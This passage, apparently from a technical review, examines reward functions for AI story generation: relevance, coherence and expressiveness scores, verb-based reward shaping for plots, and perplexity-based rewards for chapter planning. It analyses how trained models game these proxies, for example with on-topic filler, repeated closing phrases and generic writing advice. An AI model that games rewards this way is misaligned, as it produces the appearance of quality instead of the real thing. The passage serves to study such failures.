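where F(o) is the share of all such mentions that went to object o, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose 40% of the mentions for a wedding photo are of the bride, and β is 10. The word "bride" then has a weight of 5. A six-word sentence in which three ordinary words match the references has a single-word score of 3/6 = 0.5. If one of the three is "bride", the score is 7/10 = 0.7.

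The formula does not use the photograph, so a sentence gains nothing for naming a plainly visible object that no writer mentioned. The simplest way to raise the score is to name things people usually mention when describing that kind of event, such as a bride or a cake, whether or not anything happens to them in the story.

Hu and colleagues define coherence as the probability that a sentence follows the one before it. They estimate this probability with an adapted version of BERT, a pretrained language model. For examples of sentences that do not belong together, they paired sentences from two different albums. These usually differ in topic, so the classifier could do well by checking only for a shared topic, not the order of events. A storytelling model can therefore score well with remarks that fit anywhere in a story on the topic, such as "everyone was having a great time" in a story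 about a party. The score also compares only neighbouring sentences, so it does not check whether the third sentence contradicts the first.

Expressiveness is 1 minus the BLEU score of a sentence against all earlier sentences in the story, using phrases of two to four words. Despite its name, it measures only whether phrases are new, so a flat sentence in new words gets the maximum score, as does gibberish. In its plain form, BLEU is zero when no four-word phrase matches, so repeating a three-word phrase like "a great time" does not lower the expressiveness score.

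The reward is the sum of the three scores with equal weights, and each score penalizes some of the bad text that another would reward. Gibberish would score well on expressiveness but badly on relevance, while repeating one safe sentence would score well on coherence but badly on expressiveness. Hu and colleagues also kept training the model to imitate human stories, with the same weight as the reward, which keeps its output close to ordinary language much as a KL penalty would.

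A sentence can still satisfy all three formulas without telling the reader anything new. In one of the trained model's stories about a dinner, "the turkey was delicious" comes just before "it was a delicious meal". The second sentence names a likely object, stays on topic and repeats no two-word phrase. Hu and colleagues present this story as a success, partly because it mentions a meal.

### What the judges preferred

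Hu and colleagues compared their model with Wang and colleagues' system and with two other versions of their own network, one trained without a reward and one trained with BLEU as the reward. For 500 photo sequences, three crowdworkers compared each pair of stories on each quality. The first three columns give average reward scores, multiplied by 100. The last three give the percentage of judgments favouring Hu and colleagues' model, then the percentage favouring the system in that row.

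| System | Relevance score | Coherence score | Expressiveness score | Judges, relevance | Judges, coherence | Judges, expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5.46 | 7.92 | 30.76 | 64–27 | 58–34 | 61–31 |
| BLEU reward | 2.17 | 12.40 | 30.41 | 75–18 | 72–19 | 72–20 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3.27 | 9.90 | 34.98 | 62–28 | 59–31 | 59–32 |
| Three-part reward | 10.39 | 12.74 | 39.37 | – | – | – |

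People preferred the stories produced with the three-part reward to those produced by the alternatives. Yet the three-part reward scored lower than training without a reward on most of the older measures, including METEOR (33.9 compared with 34.8) and BLEU-4 (12.4 compared with 14.3), though it scored higher on CIDEr (8.6 compared with 7.2).

The coherence formula matches human judgments poorly in this table. The BLEU-trained model scores almost as high as the three-part model (12.40 and 12.74), but judges found the three-part model's stories more coherent by 72% to 19%. The BLEU-trained model also scores well above the model without a reward, although judges rated the model without a reward better when each was compared with the three-part model. The BLEU-trained model often repeated stock sentences, and one of its stories ends with "at the end of the night, we had a great time" twice. Such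 sentences are on topic, which may be why the classifier accepted them.

Hu and colleagues did not train any version with one of the three rewards removed, so their results don't show which formula improved the stories. Expressiveness accounts for almost half of the total rise in reward over the model trained without a reward. But the published expressiveness scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. The dinner story repeats almost no phrases and should score close to 100, but its published score is 41.71.

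The judges' preferences are also nearly the same for all three qualities, which suggests that many of them formed one overall opinion and applied it to every question. They were not asked which story they enjoyed more, and their instructions defined the qualities much as the rewards did, for example by describing an expressive story as one with no repetition.

### Good scores on all three, and still a worse story

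Later work gives these criteria some support. *RoViST* (2022) had people rate stories for coherence, non-repetition and how well they matched the photos. Of the three, coherence ratings agreed most closely with the judges' overall rankings, but the sum of all three agreed more closely still.

But a story can do well on all three criteria and still be worse than a human one. In *Not (yet) the whole story*, Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) scored machine and human stories for the same photos on similar criteria and measured how far apart the scores were. The best existing model they tested was LLaVA, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, and they improved an older storytelling model until it did about equally well. Both models came very close to the human scores, but people preferred the human stories by a wide margin. Neither model had trained on these scores, so reward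 hacking can't explain the gap, and the criteria must leave out something readers care about.

Surikuchi and colleagues also question whether more of each quality is always better. Human stories contain some repetition and mention things not in the photos, and no one knows the ideal amount of either. Hu and colleagues' rewards have no target amount, so training always pushes for less repetition and more named objects.

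### Word overlap as a reward in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept optimising for METEOR for a while after Wang and colleagues' experiment. *Informative Visual Storytelling with Cross-modal Rules* (2019) optimised its model mainly for METEOR, citing the correlation from 2016. Recent story generators more often learn from other signals. For example, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains its generator with a learned reward model that compares pairs of stories.

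However, word overlap has returned as a reward for general writing tasks. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from a collection of mostly writing tasks, using the BLEU score against a reference answer as the reward. On a set of creative tasks graded by an LLM judge, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the same model trained with a learned reward model and 60.4 for one trained to imitate the references.

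Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any of the models' answers before, also compared 120 pairs of answers to general prompts. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier failures to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A large language model rarely produces strings like "to be a of the", so training has little such text to reinforce. The test was also mild, because training made only a single pass through the prompts. Many of the tasks had facts or a format to match, and BLEU can reward both. The results do not show that BLEU can distinguish a good story from a dull one, and Chang and colleagues did not train a model specifically to write stories.

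## Story plots: rewarding each step towards a chosen ending

The rewards for photo stories compare a sentence with its photo or with earlier sentences, so none of them measures whether the story is moving towards an ending. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) wanted plots whose events lead up to an ending the user chose, such as two characters getting married. A program can't measure whether events lead up to an ending, so as a proxy they required the last event of the plot to contain a verb of the chosen type.

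### Plots as sequences of events

Their generator produces events instead of sentences. An event has a subject, a verb, an object and one further noun, the modifier, and the word "empty" fills any place that has no content. In one of their plots, the event for "Alexander met her" is roughly

⟨person 1, meet, female, empty⟩

To turn a corpus of stories into events, a program replaces most nouns with broader categories and each verb with its class in VerbNet, a dictionary that groups verbs by meaning and grammar. The same types of event recur in a corpus, whereas exact sentences rarely do. Martin and colleagues had already found that converting sentences to events makes the next step of a plot easier to predict.

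The generator was a recurrent network that assigned a probability to each possible next event, given only the event before it. Tambwekar and colleagues trained it on film summaries. The full collection was too varied, so they sorted it into 100 groups by topic and kept one that resembled soap operas. The goals they chose were the VerbNet classes "admire", which they took to mean falling in love, and "marry".

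Both classes are broader than that. The University of Rochester's *marry-36.2* page lists *hug*, *kiss*, *date* and *divorce* along with *marry*. The "admire" class in VerbNet (2018) includes *hate* and *despise* as well as *love*, so a plot that ends in hatred could count as a love story.

A plot from the reader study is a milder case. A cousin dies, Alexander meets a woman, and Barbara commiserates with him. After a hug, a trip to Hawaii and a robbery, the plot ends with "They adored the party." The last verb belongs to the "admire" class, so the plot meets the goal even though nobody has fallen in love.

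### Why not reward only the ending?

The simplest reward would be one point for a plot that reaches the goal and zero otherwise. Tambwekar and colleagues argued that such rewards would be too rare, because a policy gradient needs feedback after every step. Before reinforcement learning, the generator reached the goal in about 38% of its plots. These plots averaged seven events, so only about one event in 19 contained the goal verb. Training could share the point among all the events of a successful plot, but it would then reinforce irrelevant events along with useful ones.

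The problem is worse for an unusual ending, since the generator might never reach it and would then have nothing to learn from. Marriage and admiration are common in soap operas, so rewarding only the ending might have worked to some extent here, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Instead, Tambwekar and colleagues computed a score for every verb in advance and rewarded each event according to its verb's score. Guiding a learner with intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. They trained the model with a policy gradient, as in the 2016 dialogue training, but each event got credit only for its own verb, whereas each dialogue turn had received credit for the whole conversation.

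### A score for every verb

The scores rest on the observation that some verbs tend to occur near the goal. In stories where characters fall in love, "meet" is likely to come shortly before and "leave" is likely to be further away. For a verb v and a goal verb g, the distance part of the score is

r₁(v) = log Σₛ [length(s) − dₛ(v,g)]

The sum runs over the stories s in which v comes before g, and dₛ is the number of events from v to g. For two stories of 8 and 7 events, a verb that comes 2 events before the goal in the first and 1 event before it in the second scores log(6 + 6) = log 12, or about 2.48. A verb that comes 6 events before the goal in the first and 5 in the second scores log(2 + 2) = log 4, or about 1.39.

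The formula sums over stories without averaging, so it also favours common verbs. A verb that comes 6 events before the goal in ten 8-event stories scores log 20, more than the nearby verb in the example.

The frequency part corrects for this to some extent:

r₂(v) = log(k/N)

N is the number of times the verb occurs in the corpus, and k is the number of those times that it comes before the goal verb. A verb that is common in stories whether or not the goal verb follows therefore scores low. The logarithm of k/N has a maximum of 0, for a verb that always comes before the goal verb. It is −0.69 for a verb that does so half the time and −2.30 for one that does so a tenth of the time.

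The reward is the product of the two parts and a normalisation constant:

R(v) = α · r₁(v) · r₂(v)

Tambwekar and colleagues intended this to favour verbs that are both close to the goal and often found before it. But multiplying by a number that is never positive causes a problem, as an example with three invented verbs shows.

| Verb | Distance part | Frequency part | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
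| Near the goal, before it 50% of the time | 2.48 | −0.69 | −1.72 | 1.79 |
| Far from the goal, before it 50% of the time | 1.39 | −0.69 | −0.96 | 0.69 |
| Near the goal, before it 10% of the time | 2.48 | −2.30 | −5.72 | 0.18 |

The first verb should have the highest reward. With a positive α, the second verb gets it instead, because a larger distance part makes the product more negative. With a negative α, the third verb gets it, because the product is larger for verbs that rarely come before the goal. No constant α ranks all three correctly.

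The published version states that the rewards are "normalized across all the verbs in the corpus" and calls α the normalisation constant. The 2021 follow-up gives α as 1 divided by the number of verbs, which is positive and so doesn't change the order of the products. Normalisation could produce the intended ranking if the program rescaled each part to a positive range, for example from 0 to 1, before multiplying them. Adding the parts would also work, as the last column shows. The printed formula does neither, but the program probably did something like this, given how often the trained generator reached its goal.

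### Clusters that force intermediate steps

Even with a correct ranking, a generator could earn a high reward by jumping straight to the ending. To discourage this, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs by score and divided them into clusters at natural gaps in the scores. During training, the next verb had to come from the cluster one step closer to the goal than the current verb's. The generator chose the rest of the event freely.

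For the test, the generator continued a plot from each event in a held-out part of the corpus. It stopped when it reached the goal, when it ended the story itself, or at 15 events. These are the results with "admire" as the goal:

| Plots | Goal reached | Average length in events |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories in the corpus | 20% | 7.6 |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 36% | 7.1 |
| Trained on verb scores without clusters | 16% | 7.3 |
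| Trained on verb scores with clusters | 94% | 4.9 |

Training made plots reach the goal more often only when it used clusters. Averaged over both goals, the success rate was about 38% before training, 20% after training without clusters and 94% after training with them. The version without clusters wrote plots as long as before, so it was not jumping to the ending, which was the expected problem.

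Tambwekar and colleagues explain that this version rarely produced a verb from the next cluster, so it rarely earned a high reward. The clusters made the generator take steps it would seldom have taken otherwise, so training could reinforce them. The experiment therefore supports using the clusters and scores together, but gives no evidence that the scores work alone.

Training also lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each event in a story, from 48 to 7.6 with clusters and to 5.7 without them. The version without clusters had the better perplexity but reached the goal least often. Perplexity doesn't measure where the plot ends up.

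The plots with clusters shrank from about seven events to five. Length matters because, as Tambwekar and colleagues point out, it would be trivial to train a model to reach the goal in a single step. The five-event plots avoid that extreme, but a generator that moves up one cluster per event will reach the goal after roughly as many events as there are clusters. The length may reflect the number of clusters more than how well the model paces a story.

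### What readers noticed

A high goal rate shows that training worked on the proxy. To find out whether the plots had more direction, Tambwekar and colleagues asked readers, who needed the events turned back into sentences. They trained 26 people to do this, because another network's mistakes would have been hard to separate from the plot generator's. The translators were told not to add details or choose better verbs, even to improve the story. Two people translated each plot separately and then agreed on a final version.

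The study used only five plots from the trained generator, five from the original one and three from the corpus. The researchers recruited 175 people online and excluded 25 who failed a check question or skipped the written answers. Each reader saw one plot of each kind and rated their agreement with nine statements about each plot on a scale of 1 to 5.

Readers found the order of events more plausible in the trained generator's plots than in the original one's, and agreed more strongly that its stories followed a single plot (both differences were significant at the 5% level). The two generators did not differ significantly in overall quality, enjoyment, or whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours. Readers rated the human stories significantly higher than both generators' on plausible order, single plot and quality.

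Plots with a clearer direction should improve in these two ways, so the proxy seems to have captured part of the intended quality. But the evidence is thin. With 150 readers, the ratings of these plots are fairly precise, but five plots are a small sample of what a generator can produce. A plot of five events also has less room to digress than one of seven, so some of the improvement may come simply from the plots being shorter.

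The translators may also have made all the plots more sensible than the generated events were. In the sample plot, "The gathering dispersed to Hawaii" translates an event with a group as its subject, a verb from the "contribute" class and an unnamed location. The translators wrote "The community remembered their trip" for the next event, which has a gathering, a verb from the "characterize" class and an interval of time. The word "trip" connects the two sentences, but neither event contains it. Both generators benefited from this help, so the comparison between them is still fair.

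### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, has an older and more precise theory than anything else in this field. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* what form the added rewards must have to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a simulated bicycle. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points by going forward and back forever, without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real experiment from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle with a similar reward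 rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge as much for moving away as for moving closer. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any choice of potential, the best policies with the added reward are the same as without it. They also proved a converse. Any other kind of addition can make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.)

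If γ = 1 and a run passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, the added rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). Φ(s₁) cancels in the sum, leaving Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). The intermediate potentials cancel in longer runs too, so the total added reward is always the last potential minus the first, and a detour between the same two states does not change it.

Because stories end, the potential of the final state also matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that all runs from the same start share the first potential but may differ in the last one. Suppose one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the totals are 1,000 and 110 before subtracting the common starting potential, so the ending with no reward scores higher. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops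 prevents this. A plot generator would need to do the same for plots that stop at the 15-event limit.

The verb score does not have the required form. If it did, there would be a potential Φ such that

R(v′) = γ · Φ(e′) − Φ(e)

for every event e and every event e′ that could follow it, where v′ is the verb in e′. Now take two different events, e and f, and let the same event e′ follow each of them. The left-hand side is the same in both cases, so Φ(e) must equal Φ(f). Since the generator can put any event after any other, all events would have the same potential, and every verb would then have the same score. A score that tells verbs apart and ignores the previous event cannot meet the condition.

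A learner that maximises its total reward may repeat intermediate verbs instead of reaching the goal. Suppose "meet" scores 0.6 and "marry" scores 1. A plot with one meeting and a wedding earns 1.6, while a plot with fifteen meetings and no wedding earns 9. Tambwekar and colleagues did not train on totals. They credited each event only for its own verb, and their clusters pushed each new verb closer to the goal. The theorem suggests encouraging steady progress in another way, by rewarding the change in score from one verb to the next. Going from "meet" back to "leave" would then reduce the total reward.

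That change would not have solved the whole problem, however. If the original reward is one point for reaching the goal, a plot that jumps straight there scores as high as any other, and higher if later rewards are discounted. The permitted kind of shaping would not change that. The clusters were meant to change which plots count as good, because reaching the goal does not by itself make a good story. The theorem is useful when the original reward is right but hard to reach, whereas here the original reward was itself a proxy.

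### The same reward for whole sentences

Event plots have to be translated into ordinary sentences before people can easily read them. In *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore applied the verb reward to GPT-2, a pretrained language model that writes ordinary sentences. They used its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and first trained it on summaries of science fiction plots. The goals were "admire" and "discover", the second of which is a class of verbs that includes "find", "guess" and "solve".

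Replacing only the verb works in an event but often turns a full sentence into nonsense, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues used the clusters differently. They had GPT-2 write twenty candidate sentences. A sentence got its verb's full reward if the verb stayed in the same cluster or moved one cluster closer to the goal. It got a smaller reward if the verb skipped clusters and nothing if the verb moved away. They also applied a KL penalty, following Ziegler and colleagues.

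Their second method left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a small separate network to choose each next sentence from 25 candidates. The network learned by Q-learning from the same verb reward. It based its choice on a knowledge graph, a list of facts about the story's characters and objects that a program updated after every sentence.

| System | Goal reached, "admire" | Goal reached, "discover" |
|---|---|---|
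| GPT-2 before reinforcement learning | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-2 trained on the verb reward | 42% | 33% |
| Separate network, no knowledge graph | 72% | 96% |
| Separate network with knowledge graph | 92% | 98% |

The reward had brought the event generator to 94%, but it brought GPT-2 to 42% at best. Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that the verbs that move a story towards its goal may be rare in GPT-2's sentences, and the training could no longer insert them.

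Having 25 candidates for each sentence may explain much of the separate network's success. GPT-2 alone missed the "admire" goal in 83% of its stories, which ran to at most 15 new sentences. Writing 25 candidates for each of those sentences is roughly like writing 25 stories, and the chance that all of them miss is 0.83²⁵, or about 1%. A simple rule that picked the first candidate with the goal verb might have reached the goal about 99% of the time. This estimate assumes that the candidates are independent, which is only approximately true, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their network should do more than this rule, since it also has to choose sensible sentences along the way.

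Readers' judgments are more informative here than the goal rates. Sixty-four people compared pairs of stories on grammar, repetition, plausible order and the fit between neighbouring sentences. Stories from GPT-2 trained on the verb reward were less repetitive than those from the original model, but readers preferred the original's stories on the other three criteria. For plausible order, they preferred the original's by 32% to 19% when the goal was "admire" and by 48% to 23% when it was "discover", and the rest were ties. In 2019, the same kind of reward had improved the order of events.

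Readers preferred the stories from the network with the knowledge graph to those from the original GPT-2. For plausible order, the margins were 61% to 19% and 45% to 23%. Readers also preferred the grammar of the network's stories, by 58% to 13% and 72% to 9%, although the same GPT-2 had written the sentences in both sets of stories. The program discarded incomplete candidates before the network chose, which could explain part of the grammar preference. Length could explain more of it. The network's stories reached the goal after about five sentences, while GPT-2's usually ran to about 15, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues observed that the stories strayed further from the topic as they got longer.

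## Story planning rewarded by how well it predicts the real next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a language model to read a condensed account of a published novel and write a plan for the next chapter. A second model then estimated how probable the author's real chapter was without and with the plan. The more the plan raised that probability, the higher the planner's reward. This reward uses the whole chapter, whereas the verb rewards for plots score only one word in each event and need someone to choose an ending.

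They wanted chapters that readers would prefer. The reward is a proxy for this, based on their stated assumption that if a plan makes the second model more likely to produce the real chapter, it will also help that model write a better chapter of its own.

### What the planner reads

The account of the novel has five parts: a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, character sheets for three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter, and a synopsis of the next one. Synopses average 154 tokens, and chapters about 2,500. The synopsis already gives the main events, so the planner mostly has to add detail. In the synopsis of one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the real chapter, Carl answers the telephone and hears a man he has spoken to perhaps twice in his life.

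This method's main practical advantage is that nobody has to rate any stories, but it does need a good summary of every chapter. Gurung and Lapata took these summaries from SuperSummary, a website that publishes them, and used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to condense them and write the character sheets.

A model that had seen a novel in training might recall the next chapter instead of working it out. Gurung and Lapata therefore used 30 novels published in 2024 or later, after Llama's training data ended, and excluded sequels, retellings and books about characters who already existed elsewhere. However, the planner and the second model were versions of Qwen 2.5, which came out in 2024, so Qwen could have seen some of the books. The researchers say they found little evidence of this but do not describe a test.

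They divided the data by book so that the planner could not learn a test author's style from other chapters of the same novel. The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 books, the validation set had 162 from four, and the test set had 181 from four.

### From perplexity to reward

A perplexity of 12 means that a model predicting a text is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. If x is the account of the novel, a is the plan and y is the real chapter, the improvement is

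I = 100 · [PPL(y|x) − PPL(y|x,a)] / PPL(y|x)

Suppose that the perplexity of the real chapter is 12.0 without the plan and 11.4 with it. The improvement is 0.6/12.0, or 5%.

Gurung and Lapata describe two ways to turn this number into a reward. The raw version uses the improvement itself, with negative values set to zero if necessary. The version they trained on has steps at 0.05%, 1% and 2%. These are the rewards for five plans when the perplexity without a plan is 12.0:

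| Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Raw reward | Stepped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | −0.83% | 0 | 0 |
| 11.99 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 11.9 | 0.83% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 11.8 | 1.67% | 1.67 | 0.9 |
| 11.4 | 5.00% | 5.00 | 1 |

The steps give a planner credit for small gains early in training, when large ones are rare. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter planner's plans made the real chapter slightly less probable on average (−0.06%). The cap means that a plan earns no extra reward for an improvement above 2%. An improvement of 5% would be exceptional, since even the trained planner's averages on the test books ranged from 0.60% to 1.68%, depending on the genre.

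The formula uses perplexity, an average per token, because the probability of a whole chapter is too small to be useful. At a perplexity of 12, a 2,500-token chapter has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁹⁸. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about long answers in general. A model learns nothing from a reward equal to the probability of the reference answer if that probability is almost zero, but the logarithm of the probability still varies enough to be useful.

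### Training the planner

A frozen copy of the original Qwen model computed the perplexities and later wrote the chapters, so training changed only the planner. The planner wrote 16 plans for each chapter. The training method, GRPO, computes each plan's advantage by subtracting the average reward for the 16 plans from that plan's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. It makes plans with a positive advantage more probable.

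If all 16 plans fall on the same step, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from that chapter. *NOVER* (2025) uses the perplexity of a reference answer as a reward for reasoning on other tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it instead ranks the attempts within each group, with the lowest perplexity ranked highest. Ranking can separate attempts that the steps would treat as equal, but it can also give a clear advantage to an attempt that is only trivially better.

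Gurung and Lapata set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.000001, far below the 0.05 they mention as the default in some software. The penalty therefore did little to keep their planner close to ordinary language. A lower penalty had worked better in early tests, and they thought their reward was robust enough to need little restraint.

Gurung and Lapata compared the trained planner with three alternatives. In the first, the chapter-writing model worked without a plan. In the second, it used a plan from the untrained planner. In the third, they dropped the planner and trained the chapter-writing model to imitate the real chapters.

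### What readers preferred

The judges were people employed in creative writing. They read the account of the novel and two versions of the next chapter, then chose between them on six questions. Each comparison of two systems covered five chapters from each of the four test books, with one judge per pair. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of wins, losses and ties for the trained 7-billion-parameter planner:

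| Question | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8–3 | 10–6–4 |
| Characters | 7–8–5 | 8–5–7 |
| Creativity | 13–3–4 | 12–5–3 |
| Development | 9–8–3 | 10–5–5 |
| Language | 12–3–5 | 10–7–3 |
| Overall preference | 13–4–3 | 11–6–3 |

Excluding ties, readers preferred the trained planner's chapters to those written without a plan 76% of the time overall (95% range about 53% to 90%), mostly for their creativity and language. The two were about even on plot and development, and the trained planner narrowly lost on characters. This pattern is strange for a system that plans what happens in a chapter.

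The second column isolates the effect of the reward, because both systems had a plan. The trained planner's overall share there was 65%, with an uncertainty range of about 41% to 83%. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The trained planner won on all six questions, but the same judges answered them about the same chapters, so the six results are not independent.

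The judgments are also noisy. In a preliminary test, three people judged each of 20 pairs, and Gurung and Lapata measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for no better agreement than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 for overall preference and 0.06 for language. That test compared the two untrained systems, which were probably the hardest to tell apart.

The smaller planner, with 3 billion parameters, gained little. Against chapters written without a plan, its chapters won 9 comparisons and lost 8. It lost to its untrained version on creativity by 8 to 5.

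The model trained to imitate real chapters did much worse than the others. It often repeated itself, and it lost to the untrained model by 17 to 3, even though Gurung and Lapata had cut the most obvious repetitions from its text. Training the planner and training by direct imitation both aim to make the real chapters more probable, but only imitation changes the model that writes the prose, and with only about a thousand chapters that model overfitted.

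Gurung and Lapata found the largest benefit in science fiction, but this rests on five judgments about one book:

| Genre | Improvement, untrained plan | Improvement, trained plan | Trained plan against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0–0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–4–2 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–2–1 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2–2 |

Some books count towards two genres. All four of the trained planner's losses were in the two fantasy novels, where it only tied overall. Historical fiction had the smallest improvement in perplexity, but the planner did better with readers there than in fantasy. The numbers are too small to show that the reward suits some genres better than others, but there is no sign in them that readers have a clearer preference in genres where the reward is higher.

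A more direct test of the proxy used 60 pairs of chapters from the comparisons among the trained planner, the untrained planner and no plan. The correlation between the improvement and the readers' choices was 0.33, so the improvement accounts for about 11% of the variation in ranked preferences. This is more informative than a correlation measured only before training, because 40 of the pairs included a chapter from the trained planner. But part of the correlation may reflect that the trained planner's plans had higher scores and its chapters also won more often. It would then be weaker evidence that the improvement can identify the better of two plans from the same planner.

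### One author's choice among many

The author's chapter is a high standard, since judges in initial tests almost always preferred it to anything the models wrote, but it is only one of many good ways to continue the story. If a detective confronts a suspect over dinner in the real chapter, a plan in which he follows her home might lead to an equally good chapter. But that plan would make the words of the dinner scene less probable, so it would probably get a reward of zero, the same as a useless plan.

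*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* states that a reward of this kind measures support for one continuation "without assuming that it is the only valid story". This is true in that a plan can earn a reward without reproducing the chapter. But the training never rewards a plan for leading to a good alternative, so in practice it pushes the planner towards what the stories' authors did.

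The synopsis makes the problem smaller. If it says that the detective confronts the suspect over dinner, a plan that sends him elsewhere contradicts the synopsis and deserves a low score. However, the experiment shows little about inventing a plot, because the synopsis gave the planner each chapter's main events during training.

Other researchers treat a large fall in perplexity as a warning. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), one model rewrites a question so that another can solve it more easily. If the rewrite makes the correct answer too much more predictable, the method reduces the first model's reward, on the assumption that the rewrite gives the answer away. A chapter plan, however, is meant to give away what happens next. The planner cannot copy the real chapter because it never sees it, but it can repeat the synopsis, which the second model already has.

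### Details count for more than turns of the plot

The reward gives every token of the chapter equal weight, whether it belongs to a major revelation or a description of a room. In a chapter of 2,500 tokens where 20 tokens contain the main surprise, a plan that makes each of those 20 ten times as probable, and changes nothing else, improves perplexity by 1.8%. A plan that makes every token in the chapter 2% more probable improves it by almost 2.0%. The second plan could do this by conveying the general tone and the names of the characters present, without anticipating the surprise.

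Some related rewards give easy words even more weight. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes RLPR, which averages the probabilities of the reference tokens instead of their logarithms. Raising a surprising word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the sum, less than raising a predictable word's from 0.90 to 0.91. With logarithms, the first increase would add about 200 times as much as the second.

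Gurung and Lapata do not report which words became more probable, so they do not test the suspicion directly. Readers preferred the trained planner's chapters to those written without a plan on creativity and language but not on plot, which fits the suspicion. They also preferred the trained planner to the untrained one on plot, 10 to 6, which is evidence against it, though the difference could easily be chance.

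Training also made the planner copy more. The share of three-word sequences in its output that did not occur in the account of the novel fell from 61% to 30%, and the overlap grew most with the character sheets. In one published example, much of the trained planner's reasoning retells earlier chapters. The reward formula uses only the plan at the end of the output, so copying in the reasoning does not directly raise the reward. But when a plan scores well, training reinforces everything the planner wrote before it. The finished chapters also seem to contain slightly more copied text. The share of new three-word sequences barely changed (77.5% with untrained plans and 77.2% with trained ones), but ROUGE-L precision rose from 0.282 to 0.306. Gurung and Lapata take this rise as a sign that more of the chapters' text came directly from the account of the novel.

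### Filler that earned full marks

Likelihood is a dangerous reward for text that the model writes itself. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a model that received a bonus when its answers were probable under a reference model. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became very repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%, and the response quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

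Padding a plan with predictable text does not in itself raise the reward for Gurung and Lapata's planner, because the reward is based on the likelihood of the author's chapter, not of the plan. Even so, empty text does not score badly in their own example.

The example is a plan for Chapter 10 of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which pregnant girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained planner's plan lists the events in order, from the girls gathering ingredients to the doctor vomiting, and improved perplexity by 1.50%. The trained planner's plan mentions the spell briefly, then jumps to the end of the novel. Nine of its sentences begin "The chapter ends with", four of them followed by "a sense of closure", and it adds that "the readers have enjoyed the story". This plan improved perplexity by 2.58%, enough for the full reward of 1.

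Gurung and Lapata acknowledge some cases of significant repetition and suggest more data or a stronger KL penalty as remedies. A stronger penalty might reduce the repetition, but the reward would still rank this plan above the better one. They also do not report the score of an empty or irrelevant plan, which would show how much of a typical improvement is unrelated to the story.

The same group returned to the problem later that year. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that the original reward had led the planner to produce generic writing advice, such as the remark that the chapter is interesting. General remarks of this kind may make almost any chapter of fiction a little more probable. They therefore subtracted half the improvement that the same plan brought to a random chapter from another book:

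R = I(real chapter) − 0.5 · I(random chapter)

Suppose a generic plan improves prediction of the real chapter by 2.0% and of the random one by 1.8%, while a specific plan improves prediction of the real chapter by 1.6% and makes prediction of the random one 0.2% worse.

| Plan | Original improvement | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Specific | 1.6 | 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7 |

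The new reward reverses the order. Generic advice still earns some reward, because a plan that helps every chapter equally keeps half its improvement. A plan can also gain by naming the book's characters without describing what they do, because the names make another book's chapter less probable. Gurung and colleagues suggest comparing with other chapters of the same book, which would require a plan to be specific to the current events. However, the planner might then avoid true facts about characters who appear throughout, as they acknowledge.

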